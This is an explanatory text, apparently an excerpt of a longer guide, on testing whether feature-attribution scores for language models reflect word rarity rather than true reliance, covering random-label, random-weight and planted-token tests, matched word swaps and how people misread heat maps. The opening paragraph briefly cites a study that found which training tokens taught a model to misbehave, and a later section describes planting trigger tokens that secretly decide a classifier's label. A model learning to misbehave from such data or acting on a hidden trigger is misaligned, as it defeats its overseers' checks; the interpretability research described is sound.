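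A selection matched for surprisal would be a better control, but it is hard to construct at this size. If 80 per cent of the most surprising tokens are among the top scorers, the remaining 20 per cent are too few to match them. The researchers could leave out fewer tokens, or ignore the scores and choose the 40 per cent with the highest surprisal. If selecting by surprisal alone reduced misalignment as much as selecting by score, the attribution scores would have added nothing.

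The result also comes from a single training run per condition. It identifies which training tokens taught the model to misbehave, not which words of a prompt the model relies on when it answers.

### Where the controls fail

Statistical controls give less precise estimates when the predictors are strongly correlated. Surprisal and self-information correlated at 0.57 in the data of Opedal and colleagues, which makes the uncertainty about each coefficient about 1.2 times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated. The two Spanish frequency lists correlated at 0.95, which would make it 3.2 times the uncorrelated value if both were in the same regression. This is a good reason to run a separate regression with each list, as Portillo López did.

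A frequency list may also differ from the model's training data. Suppose a word's frequency in the training data correlates with both its score and its ablation effect at −0.70, and nothing else connects the two. The score and the effect then correlate at 0.49, and their partial correlation controlling for training frequency is 0. If the auditor instead controls for a list that correlates with the training frequencies at only 0.90, the partial correlation is 0.15. The scores then seem to carry information beyond frequency, but only because the auditor used the wrong frequencies. A larger sample only makes this false result look more certain.

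Properties other than frequency also need controls. Word length still explained about 7 to 12 per cent of the variance in reading times after Opedal and colleagues removed its overlap with frequency. A language model doesn't process letters as a reader does, but long words are often split into more tokens, which can raise their scores. Grammar may matter as well. Wang, Wu and Li (2025), in *Structure leads and dominates comprehension in naturalistic reading*, found that the depth of a sentence's grammatical structure predicted departures from word-by-word reading better than word familiarity or surprisal did.

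A partial correlation that assumes straight-line relationships with rarity can mislead when those relationships are curved, even if the word frequencies are exact. Suppose five words have rarities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, scores of 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, and ablation effects of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Rarity completely determines both the scores and the effects, yet the partial correlation between them is 0.98, because subtracting the straight-line fits leaves almost the same curve in both. Comparing words of equal rarity avoids this mistake, as do regressions that allow for curves.

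Controlling for frequency can also remove the evidence that an attribution method is faithful. Suppose a search model weights each query word exactly by its IDF, and an attribution method reports these weights correctly. Controlling for IDF then leaves no variation in the scores, so a perfectly faithful method appears to provide no information about the model. The search models that resemble BM25 are close to this case.

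For such models, a better test is to hold the ablation effect constant and check whether the scores still follow frequency. With exact measurements, the faithful method would pass. But ablation effects are noisy, especially if the auditor tries only a few replacements for each word. Suppose a model's true reliance on a word correlates with log frequency at −0.60, and the measured ablation effects correlate with true reliance at 0.70. Even a score that equals true reliance would then have a partial correlation with frequency of −0.47, the same value that looked like an artefact in the earlier example. An auditor should therefore repeat the ablations with different replacements and check how well the results agree before blaming the attribution method.

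## Testing the method with random labels, random weights and planted signals

Statistical controls depend on ablation effects, which are often noisy. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating cases where they know beforehand what the scores should look like. They can train a model on labels that no word predicts, replace a model's weights with random numbers, or plant a word that determines the label. If the wrong words then score highly, the attribution method is a likely cause.

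### Random labels

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained classifiers on meaningless sequences. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops at random, and another mixed full stops and commas. In a third, every sequence contained the same punctuation marks, once each, in random order. Each dataset had 8,000 training sequences and 1,000 test sequences, with two equally common labels assigned at random. As expected, the classifiers performed at chance level.

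The researchers fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, with ten random seeds each. They applied six attribution methods and recorded the top-scoring token of every test sequence. If a method has no lexical bias, each type of token should come top equally often. They measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the actual distribution $P$ and this even distribution $U$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,U) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+U)$$

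A distance of 0 means no bias, and larger values mean more. The table combines all ten seeds.

| Method | "table", "the", full stop: BERT | ModernBERT | Full stop, comma: BERT | ModernBERT | Unique punctuation: BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| IG | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
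| IG times input | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| LIME | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| SHAP (Partition) | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The plain gradient had the strongest lexical bias, 0.56, for ModernBERT on unique punctuation. The distance would be this large if one mark ranked first in about 65 per cent of the sequences and the others shared the rest equally. With only two types of token, the distance can't exceed 0.56 even if one always ranks first, so values from different datasets are not directly comparable.

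ModernBERT mostly showed more lexical bias than BERT but less position bias. For ModernBERT, the plain gradient's position bias reached 0.66 on full stops and commas but was only 0.05 on unique punctuation, where its lexical bias was highest. So a method can look unbiased if an auditor checks only words or only positions.

Kamp and colleagues attribute these biases to the methods rather than the models. They applied the methods to the same models, so the gap between 0.56 for the plain gradient and 0.18 for IG can't come from the model alone. But random labels don't guarantee that a model ignores its input. A classifier could, by chance, assign one label a higher probability whenever a question mark comes early, and a high score for the question mark would then be correct.

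Two common checks of faithfulness, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, did not detect the bias. Comprehensiveness measures how much the probability of the correct label drops when the top-scoring token is removed, and sufficiency measures how much it drops when only that token is kept. On unique punctuation, both were between −0.07 and 0.01 for every method, and 0.00 for the plain gradient.

These averages should be close to zero whatever the model does, though Kamp and colleagues take the near-zero values as a sign that the models had found nothing in the data to exploit. Suppose removing a question mark always lowers the probability of label 1 by 0.2 and raises the probability of label 0 by the same amount. Each label is correct for half of the sequences, so the changes in the correct label's probability average to zero. Averaging the absolute changes would have shown whether the models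 relied on the top-scoring tokens.

These experiments used only common tokens, so the results show lexical bias, not a trend with word frequency. To test for such a trend, researchers could fill the random sequences with single-token nouns from several frequency bands.

In a test on real text, the same researchers trained the models to recognise statements about causes. Each input joined three sentences, which either all described causes or all did not, and every set of three appeared in all six possible orders. The models were nearly always right. For BERT, LIME mostly picked causal verbs such as "increases". For ModernBERT, IG also picked punctuation and determiners. A model can rely on these tokens, as the previous sections showed, even though they look like implausible choices.

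### Random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared scores before and after randomising a model's weights. They started with the layer nearest the output and worked down until they had randomised every layer. If a method's scores hardly change, they aren't much use for finding out what the model learned.

The tests used image classifiers, where each pixel gets a score. Randomizing the weights changed the gradients substantially, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same picture for a random network as for a trained one. With integrated gradients (IG) and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The absolute scores also still correlated with the originals, but the correlation between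 signed scores fell to zero almost immediately.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the failed methods with an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using a model. A list of word frequencies could play the same role for text, because it can also produce plausible scores without a model.

They also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. For handwritten digits, IG scores changed sign in places, but the digit's shape was still clear. Someone looking only at a picture of the scores could have mistaken it for an explanation of a properly trained model.

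Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated both tests on a BERT model for film-review sentiment in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. The scores changed much more than they had for images. After randomisation, the median cosine similarity between old and new IG scores was close to zero. They explain that IG multiplies each gradient by the input, so a bright pixel remains visible, whereas for text they summed positive and negative values across each token's embedding that largely cancelled.

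This result doesn't rule out a frequency artefact, because cosine similarity depends on sign. Suppose two common words score 1 and 1 in the trained model, and two rare words score 4 and 4. If randomisation changes these scores to 1, −1, 4 and −4, the cosine similarity between the two sets is 0, but the rare words still have the largest absolute scores.

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) reports worse results for text. It compared trained models with untrained ones, and compared models that behaved equivalently and differed only in their random initialisation. Attribution methods failed both tests. However, different rankings for equivalent models may still be correct, because two models can reach the same answers by relying on different words.

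### Why the random-weights test can mislead

A method can pass the random-weights test by producing noise. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proved that random, uninformative scores do very well on the usual measure of image similarity, because two sets of random scores are unrelated. A method that scored words at random would pass for the same reason. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, therefore treats the test as necessary but not sufficient, and recommends repeating it with several sets of random weights.

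Binder and colleagues also dispute that a faithful method has to pass the random-weights test. When only the upper layers are random, the lower layers still work, and any input feature they filter out can't affect the output. A faithful method should therefore give that feature a low score both before and after randomisation. Many networks also have residual connections, which carry information past each layer. In one such image network, the logits were clearly correlated before and after a layer was randomised, so similar explanations were appropriate.

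In their experiments, guided backpropagation did badly on the random-weights test, but when they blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction, it clearly outperformed gradients, gradient times input and IG. They conclude that researchers shouldn't rank or reject methods on the random-weights test alone.

Researchers still use modified versions of the test. *Playing the network backward* (2026), for example, applies it to images but leaves out the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticised.

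### A version of the test for word frequency

An auditor who suspects a frequency artefact only needs to know whether the scores still follow word frequency after randomisation, not whether the scores change. No published study appears to have tested this, so the following is a proposed design.

The random-weights test can follow the example of Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), who compared trained and randomised models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They studied sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that people can try to interpret. For Pythia models with up to about seven billion parameters, the features' scores on standard measures of interpretability were often similar for trained and randomised models. The randomised models' features tended to respond to just one or a few tokens.

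Heap and colleagues randomised some models completely and others except for the input and output embeddings. They drew the new weights from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as each original weight matrix. The frequency test could use the same two versions:

1. Compute the scores for many sentences in the trained model, and correlate their absolute values with log frequency within each sentence.
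2. Randomise every layer but keep the trained embeddings, and repeat the measurement with several random seeds.
3. Randomise the embeddings as well, and repeat it again.

| Models in which rare words score higher | Likely source of the link |
|---|---|
| Trained, random with trained embeddings, and fully random | Number of word pieces, position or repetition |
| Trained, and random with trained embeddings | Embeddings |
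| Trained only | What the other layers learned, or a formula that uses the model's own predictions |

Randomising the embeddings removes the frequency information in both their lengths and their directions. When each embedding has 768 entries drawn from the same distribution, centred near zero, the lengths vary by only about 3 per cent. To separate the effects of length and direction, the auditor could add a model in which each embedding keeps its trained length but points in a random direction. If attribution scores still follow frequency in this model but not when the lengths are nearly equal, length is the likely cause.

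If attribution scores are linked to word frequency only in the trained model, the model may have learned to weight rare words, or it may rely on informative words, which are often rare. The scoring formula could also cause the link. For example, the scores of Shilpika and colleagues can't exceed a token's surprisal. A random model with a vocabulary of 50,000 might give every token a probability near 1/50,000, so every token's score would have nearly the same limit, about 15.6 bits. The formula's bias toward surprising tokens would then disappear in the random model, even though the bias comes from the method.

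Attribution scores can be linked to word frequency in a random model without being wrong. Residual connections carry token embeddings through a transformer, so if rare tokens have longer embeddings, a random model's output may really depend on them more. The auditor should therefore also measure causal reliance in each random model. If rare words score higher but swapping them changes the output no more than swapping common words does, the scores contain a frequency artefact.

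### Planted signals

Instead of removing everything a model has learned, researchers can teach it a rule that they know. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this by planting words in three datasets of film reviews and online comments:

1. They copied some of the examples, inserted new tokens at random positions, and let these tokens determine the label. Adding the copies made each dataset 20 per cent larger.
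2. They trained one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
3. They tested both on texts that all contained planted tokens. The first model got nearly all of them right and the second only half, so the first must have been using the planted tokens.
4. They checked whether each attribution method ranked the planted tokens at the top.

In the simplest rule, a single token determined the label. In another, a token determined the label only if a second token was also present, and in a third, the label depended on the order of two tokens. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022), a summary of the work, gives the example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", which is negative because "zeroa" comes before "onea". A review with only one of the two words keeps its original label.

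The table shows the share of planted tokens in short film reviews that each method ranked first, for the simplest rule, or in the top two, for the others. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads text one word at a time.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, token and context | BERT, order | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token and context | LSTM, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
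| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| IG, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

For BERT, the gradient norm found almost every planted token, while IG from a zero baseline missed most of them under two of the rules. For the LSTM, the gradient norm usually found only one token of a pair. Bastings and colleagues conclude that a method that works on one model can fail on another. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

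Sarpong and Commey value this kind of test because it establishes what the model relies on, which highlights by human readers can't do.

### Why rare planted tokens are not enough

Bastings and colleagues planted tokens that did not occur in the original datasets and added them to the models' vocabularies, so BERT had never seen them in its general training. On any list of English word frequencies, "zeroa" would be rarer than every ordinary word. But the planted tokens were not rare in the later training on reviews, where about 17 per cent of the examples contained tokens that determined the label.

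A method that ranked tokens by rarity alone would therefore score 1.00 in every column of the table. The gradient norm wasn't measuring only rarity in the LSTM, because a rarity ranking would have found both tokens of each pair and the gradient norm didn't. For BERT, the test can't show whether the gradient norm found the planted tokens because they were important or because they were unusual. Hollenstein and Beinborn's correlations make the second possibility worth checking.

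In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) planted common words in 12,000 beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in those labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Only the articles now predicted the label, and a small LSTM with an attention layer used them to reach more than 97 per cent accuracy.

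The articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words and received 8.6 per cent of the attention. Their average share over 11 training runs was 10.3 per cent. If attention showed what the model relied on, nearly all of it should have gone to the articles. This may be partly because the LSTM had passed information about the articles to neighbouring words before the attention layer.

In a second experiment, only the articles in one half of each review predicted the label. When these were in the second half, they received 12.0 per cent of the attention on average, while the uninformative articles in the first half received 12.6 per cent. Here, attention did not distinguish between words that were equally common but differed in importance.

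For text, Zhou and colleagues tested only attention and models that select a few words before classifying, so it remains unknown how gradient norms or IG would perform on common planted words. The word-selecting models mostly picked out the articles well in the first experiment, but in the second they also selected uninformative articles.

A fairer test would plant both rare and common tokens, and vary whether they matter:

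| Planted token | Does it decide the label? | Score that follows rarity | Faithful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Yes | High | High |
| Rare | No | High | Low |
| Common | Yes | Low | High |
| Common | No | Low | Low |

Only the two middle cases distinguish a faithful score from one that follows rarity. For example, in Filippova and Ebert's review with "zeroa" alone, that rare token doesn't decide the label. If it still gets the top score, and replacing it doesn't change the model's output, the method has overrated it.

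Bastings and colleagues mention that the planted signal could be an existing word, such as the common word "not", as long as no example in the data contradicts the rule. Researchers could choose existing words from several frequency bands and plant each the same number of times. The model would then have seen some words more often than others in general training, but all of them equally often while learning the rule.

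### Longer prompts and newer models

In their 2025 paper *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduced a benchmark for chatbot-type models. They hid a sentence like "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long, irrelevant text and asked Llama 2 for the password. They calculated the share of the total attribution score that went to the hidden sentence, the question and the general instructions at the start.

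All seven existing methods gave more than half of the total score to the irrelevant text, even in short prompts. Beyond 2,000 tokens, several did little better than spreading the score evenly. Part of this decline occurs because longer prompts contain more irrelevant tokens. If 100 relevant tokens score 10 each and every irrelevant token scores 1, the relevant share is 67 per cent with 500 irrelevant tokens but 20 per cent with 4,000, even though every relevant token still outranks every irrelevant one.

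In their example for one method, much of the misplaced score falls on common function words and punctuation. This is the opposite of a bias toward rare words, but common tokens have an advantage because they are so numerous, as in the lists of Im and colleagues. Comparing average scores per token across frequency bands would show whether the method gives common tokens higher scores.

The researchers chose keywords that they expected to be missing from the model's training data. This makes the model less likely to know the answer already, but it also helps any method that favours rare words. The choice worked better for "Hagazin", which the tokeniser splits into four pieces, than for "Yin". The tokeniser keeps "Yin" whole, so the model had probably seen it in training.

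Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark from their invented facts to test training-data attribution. It could have a similar problem if those facts include unusual names, because a method could then find the right documents by matching rare words. Adding documents that use the same names but don't state the facts could rule this out.

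## Testing one explanation with frequency-matched edits

Tests with random labels and planted words show how an attribution method behaves in general, but an auditor often wants to check the heat map for one prompt, which colours each word by its score. The most direct check is to replace a high-scoring word with equally rare words and see whether the model's answer changes.

### A worked example

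Suppose a model reads "Ottoline ate at the hotel. The soup was not good and the waiter was churlish. Was the guest satisfied?" and answers "No". An auditor computes the gradient norm for each word and finds that "Ottoline" has the highest. The auditor then tests two words that are relevant to the question, "churlish" and "not", and two irrelevant words, "Ottoline" and "at".

For each word, a language model can suggest alternatives that fit the sentence, and the auditor keeps those close to the original in word frequency, surprisal and number of tokens. After each swap, the auditor records the log-odds of "No" against "Yes", which are 4.0 (a probability of 98 per cent) before any swap. All the numbers are invented.

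| Word | Rare? | Relevant? | Score | Log-odds after each swap | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoline | Yes | No | 0.40 | Leocadia 4.1, Thomasina 3.9, Ermintrude 4.1 | 0.1 |
| churlish | Yes | Yes | 0.35 | affable 1.9, urbane 2.2, surly 4.0 | 1.3 |
| not | No | Yes | 0.20 | very −1.5, so −1.3, quite −0.2 | 5.0 |
| at | No | No | 0.05 | near 4.1, in 4.0, by 3.8 | 0.1 |

The two rare words score three times as high on average as the two common ones (0.375 against 0.125), but swapping the rare words changes the answer much less (0.7 against 2.55). The relevant words score only 1.2 times as high as the irrelevant ones, although swapping them has about 30 times the effect. In this prompt, the scores mostly follow rarity, but the high score for "churlish" is justified because the model does use that word.

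The auditor should look at the individual swaps as well as the averages. Replacing "churlish" with "surly" changes nothing because the two words mean nearly the same thing. An auditor who tried only "surly" would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the waiter's manners.

The rest of the prompt also has to stay plausible after a swap. "The soup was very good and the waiter was churlish" is slightly odd because most writers would use "but" instead of "and". A replacement can match the original word's surprisal and still make later words less likely, so the auditor should compare the probability of the whole prompt before and after each swap.

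### Changing only the rarity

Frequency matching matters because an unmatched swap changes both the word and how common it is. If "Anna" replaced "Ottoline" and the model's answer changed, the cause could be the different name or its higher frequency.

But matched swaps can't reveal a model that responds to rarity itself, because they hold rarity constant. To test for this, the auditor can try names of different frequencies and recompute the attribution score each time:

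| Name | Zipf value | Score | Log-odds of "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoline | 1 | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| Leocadia | 1 | 0.39 | 4.1 |
| Rosalind | 3 | 0.24 | 4.0 |
| Anna | 5 | 0.09 | 3.9 |

The score falls by more than three quarters when "Anna" replaces "Ottoline", but the answer hardly changes, so the drop is a frequency artefact. If the log-odds had dropped to 2.5 with "Anna", the model would be relying on the name's rarity, and the high score for "Ottoline" would have been right.

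The auditor should also check how many tokens each name has, because adding up the token scores could explain much of the difference.

### Backup words and interactions

Single swaps miss words when each is enough on its own to produce the same answer. Suppose another model answers "No" whenever it finds at least one complaint. The answer then changes only if the auditor replaces both "not" with "very" and "churlish" with "affable".

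Two words interact if the effect of changing both differs from the sum of their separate effects. With $x_a$ and $x_b$ for the prompts with one word changed and $x_{ab}$ for the prompt with both changed, the interaction is

$$I = f(x) - f(x_a) - f(x_b) + f(x_{ab})$$

| Pair of words | Original | First changed | Second changed | Both changed | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "churlish", either is enough | 4 | 4 | 4 | −2 | −6 |
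| "not" and "good" | 4 | −1.5 | −1 | 5 | 11.5 |

In the second row, the swaps turn "not good" into "very good", "not bad" and "very bad". Each single swap shows that the model relies on the swapped word, but adding the two effects predicts log-odds of −6.5 for "very bad", while the actual value is 5.

Testing every pair of words quickly requires many runs of the model. This 19-word prompt has 171 pairs, which would take 1,539 runs with three replacements per word. Choosing words by meaning and replacing all the complaints at once takes fewer runs. If the answer changes only then, the remaining complaints were enough to keep it the same when one was replaced, and their scores may be right even though the single swaps had no effect.

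Some tokens, such as the line breaks and indentation that scored high in Im and colleagues' models, have no natural alternatives, so an auditor has to intervene inside the model to test them. In one Gemma example, adding a vector at a single filler token shifted the predicted next words towards those of the other prompt.

### Why deletion misleads

Deleting a word is simpler than finding a matched replacement, but it often leaves an unnatural sentence. This could make rare words seem more important, because they are often nouns and adjectives that a sentence needs. Deleting "not" leaves the example fluent, but deleting "churlish" makes it break off at "the waiter was".

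Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often such edits produce unnatural text. They tested a two-billion-parameter Gemma fine-tuned to classify film reviews, and the general chat version. They changed the highest-scoring 10 to 50 per cent of tokens in sentences from the reviews, and counted a result as unnatural if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave 99 per cent of the original sentences. The ranges cover three attribution methods.

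| Change to the top-scoring tokens | Unnatural, fine-tuned model (%) | Unnatural, chat model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| An editor model writes new words | 0.4–2.0 | 1.3–10.9 |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9–81.4 |
| Blocking attention to them | 0.0–0.1 | 62.6–80.9 |
| Replacement with a mask token | 0.0–0.5 | 93.3–98.5 |
| Replacement with an unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8 | 97.3–99.8 |

For the chat model, every type of edit except rewriting often produced text unlike anything in the original data. The low figures for the fine-tuned model don't prove that deletion is harmless for that model, because fine-tuning can make a model worse at detecting odd text.

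Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh then used the editor models to compare attribution methods. They masked the top-scoring 10 per cent of tokens and asked an editor to fill the gaps so that the text fitted the opposite label. If the classifier's answer didn't change, they masked another 10 per cent, up to half of the text. A better method should change the answer with fewer masked tokens.

On the film-review sentences, changing the fine-tuned model's label required editing 32 to 36 per cent of the tokens when they were ranked by gradient norm, compared with 44 to 46 per cent when they were ranked by random scores. Integrated gradients (IG) and a version of SHAP did no better than random scores, though the researchers computed IG with only five steps. In the chat model, the best method, erasure, required editing about 41 per cent of the tokens, compared with 44 to 45 per cent for random scores. On news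 stories, no method consistently beat random scores in the chat model. These figures may understate the differences because the researchers counted texts whose label never changed as 50 per cent.

This test can't rule out that the methods succeed because their scores follow word frequency. An editor can reverse a review's sentiment more easily by replacing an adjective than by replacing "the", so a method that just picked rare words might do well. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh compared the methods only with random scores. A baseline that masks the rarest words first would also have been useful.

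The choice of replacement also matters for methods that calculate scores. *DeltaTrace* (2026) replaces the embeddings of prompt tokens with the embedding of an end-of-text marker, then divides the resulting change in a fixed response's log-probability among the tokens. The scores add up exactly to that change, but the comparison prompt is not one that anyone would write. Shilpika and colleagues likewise warn that deletion tests of different methods are comparable only if they alter the text in the same way.

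IG can use a real word as its baseline. Suppose the baseline is the same prompt with "Leocadia" instead of "Ottoline", and both names have the same number of tokens. All the other embeddings are identical, so their scores are 0. By completeness, the name's score is $f(x) - f(x')$, which is the effect of the swap. The auditor can get the same number by running the model twice, without computing gradients.

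### Tests that reward keeping more words

Some benchmarks treat each score as a probability to avoid abrupt deletion. Soft-NS keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score, otherwise sets it to zero, and measures how close the output stays to the original. Soft-NC is more likely to remove high-scoring tokens and measures how far the output moves.

Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that Soft-NS gives an unfair advantage to methods that assign high scores overall, because it keeps more of the text for them. On film reviews with Llama 3.1, random scores kept 80 words on average and ranked second of eight methods on Soft-NS, at 0.132, while IG kept 18 words and reached 0.089.

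Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that each method keeps the same share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens on average:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, a method that scores two words 0.64 and 0.16 keeps 0.8 words on average, while one that scores them 0.8 and 0.4 keeps 1.2. For $\pi = 0.6$, the first method needs $\alpha = 1/2$, which changes its scores to 0.8 and 0.4, so both methods then get the same result.

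After the correction, random scores had the lowest average on Soft-NS in both models that Huang and Chan tested, and no method was clearly best. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest averages on Soft-NC. In one model, this lead depends on unusually large values on a dataset of yes-or-no questions. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, slightly below the 0.57 of plain attention weights.

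Most methods also beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text. The corrected tests still set embeddings to zero, so they use unnatural input, as Huang and Chan acknowledge.

### Learning scores from ablations

Ablating every token of every prompt takes many runs of the model. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, reduce this cost by learning which attention heads predict the effects of ablations. Their method, AT2, scores token $j$ as

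$$\text{score}_j = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_{hj}$$

where $a_{hj}$ is the average attention that head $h$ pays to the token while the model writes its response, and $\theta_h$ is a learned coefficient for that head. To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples and hid about half of the tokens at random, 32 times per example. They then chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted how probable the original response remained.

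This training takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of a single run. Fitting scores to each response separately requires at least 32 runs for similar quality, so AT2 takes less total computation after about 2,000 explanations.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three models with up to eight billion parameters, using 400 examples from each dataset. They measured how much the response's log-probability fell when they removed the five top-scoring parts of the input, and how well the scores predicted the effects of removing random parts of the input. AT2 consistently beat gradient norms and average attention on both measures, and roughly matched scores fitted to each response separately. AT2's coefficients worked about as well when learned from general instructions as when learned from the task itself.

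AT2 could still overrate rare words. If rare words matter more on average in the training examples, it may learn to rely on heads that attend to rare words. "Ottoline" could then score high in a prompt where the name is irrelevant. AT2 also learns from hiding tokens by blocking attention, one of the changes that produced unnatural input in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's chat model. Training on frequency-matched replacements instead might reduce both problems, though nobody appears to have tried it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that AT2 ignores interactions between tokens, so it can't identify words that supply the same information.

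### Scoring the steps of a model's reasoning

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) scores whole steps of a model's written reasoning. Its method, AttriCoT, removes each sentence of the question and each reasoning step in turn, and measures the change in the average log-probability of the tokens in every later step. It then fits a linear model to these changes. This requires one run per part, so a question of five sentences with 90 reasoning steps and a five-part answer takes 100 runs.

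Wei and colleagues tested the scores by removing up to 20 per cent of the text before a step, highest-ranked parts first, and recording how far the step's log-probability fell. The table shows the area under the resulting curve for school mathematics problems, where higher is better. The earlier method Thought Anchors compares the model's predictions for all possible next tokens, not just the ones it wrote.

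| Method | DeepSeek Llama 8B | DeepSeek Qwen 14B | DeepSeek Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT, single removals | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| AttriCoT, single and double removals | 232.4 | 218.6 | 139.7 | 168.0 |
| Thought Anchors | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Best ranking from asking a language model | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |

Across five datasets and four models, AttriCoT with single removals beat Thought Anchors in 19 of 20 comparisons. But AttriCoT had an advantage, because the test also removes steps and measures the same log-probability that AttriCoT uses for its scores. We can infer little from this result about what would happen if someone replaced a step with a plausible alternative.

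With single removals, the linear fit reproduces leave-one-out, so AttriCoT can miss a step when another step can replace it. Adding double removals doubled the computation but improved the results by less than 1 per cent on these problems. One reason may be that a linear model has no separate term for the joint effect of two steps.

Rare words can also raise the score of a step. Suppose a later step has ten tokens, including "Ottoline", and only one earlier step mentions the name. Removing that earlier step might lower the log-probability of "Ottoline" by 8 and the average over the ten tokens by 0.8. Removing the step that settles the verdict might lower the log-probability of "No" by 3 and the average by 0.3. The step with the name then scores higher, although it only supplies the guest's name. Replacing "Ottoline" with "Anna" throughout the text would show how much of the score comes from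 the name being rare.

### How people read heat maps

Even when the scores are right, the auditor may misread them. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed people sentences with coloured words and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one of the words was to the model. In their first study, 50 people rated words in 150 sentences from English online reviews. The colours were random, so any link between the ratings and the words had to come from the readers.

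Although the colours already showed each word's importance, ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. One likely reason is that a longer word has a larger coloured area. People also gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words, apparently because their own views of what should matter influenced their ratings. In the restaurant example, this could make "churlish" seem more important than its colour indicates.

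Schuff and colleagues again found an effect of length in a German study and in an English study that used real IG scores. Word frequency had a significant effect only in the IG study. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on Wikipedia sentences, showing random scores to 64 people and SHAP scores to 36. They confirmed the effect of length but found no significant effect of frequency (p = 0.84 and 0.64).

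Length mattered in all five experiments, but frequency mattered in only one. Even if frequency had no effect, five independent tests at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one significant result 23 per cent of the time. The evidence that frequency itself biases readers is therefore weak. But rare words tend to be long, so the bias towards longer words can still make an auditor overrate rare words.

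In the experiment with random scores, the colour of a neighbouring word also affected how important a word seemed. A strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important, while a strongly coloured neighbour from outside the phrase tended to make a word seem less important.

Bar charts removed the effect of word length in the IG study, probably because every word's bar has the same width. Schuff and colleagues also adjusted the colours to compensate for readers' biases. This stopped the ratings from drifting during the experiment but left a different distortion from word length. An auditor is therefore better off with a bar chart or a plain list of numbers.

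### An audit procedure

An auditor who suspects that a rare word's score is a frequency artefact can take these steps in order:

1. **Fix the target.** Choose an alternative answer, compute the scores for the contrast between the two answers, and show them as a bar chart. If the rare word is no longer near the top, the earlier choice of target or the colours explain its apparent importance, and there is no need to test for a frequency artefact.
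2. **Compare the scores with simple word properties.** Rank the words by frequency, length and number of tokens. If the rare word also ranks high on these lists, an artefact is possible, but no correlation at this step is enough to call the score one.
3. **Make matched swaps.** Try at least five equally rare replacements with different meanings. If the answer's log-odds move clearly more than they do for an irrelevant word such as "at", the model relies on the word, and its high score is not just an artefact.
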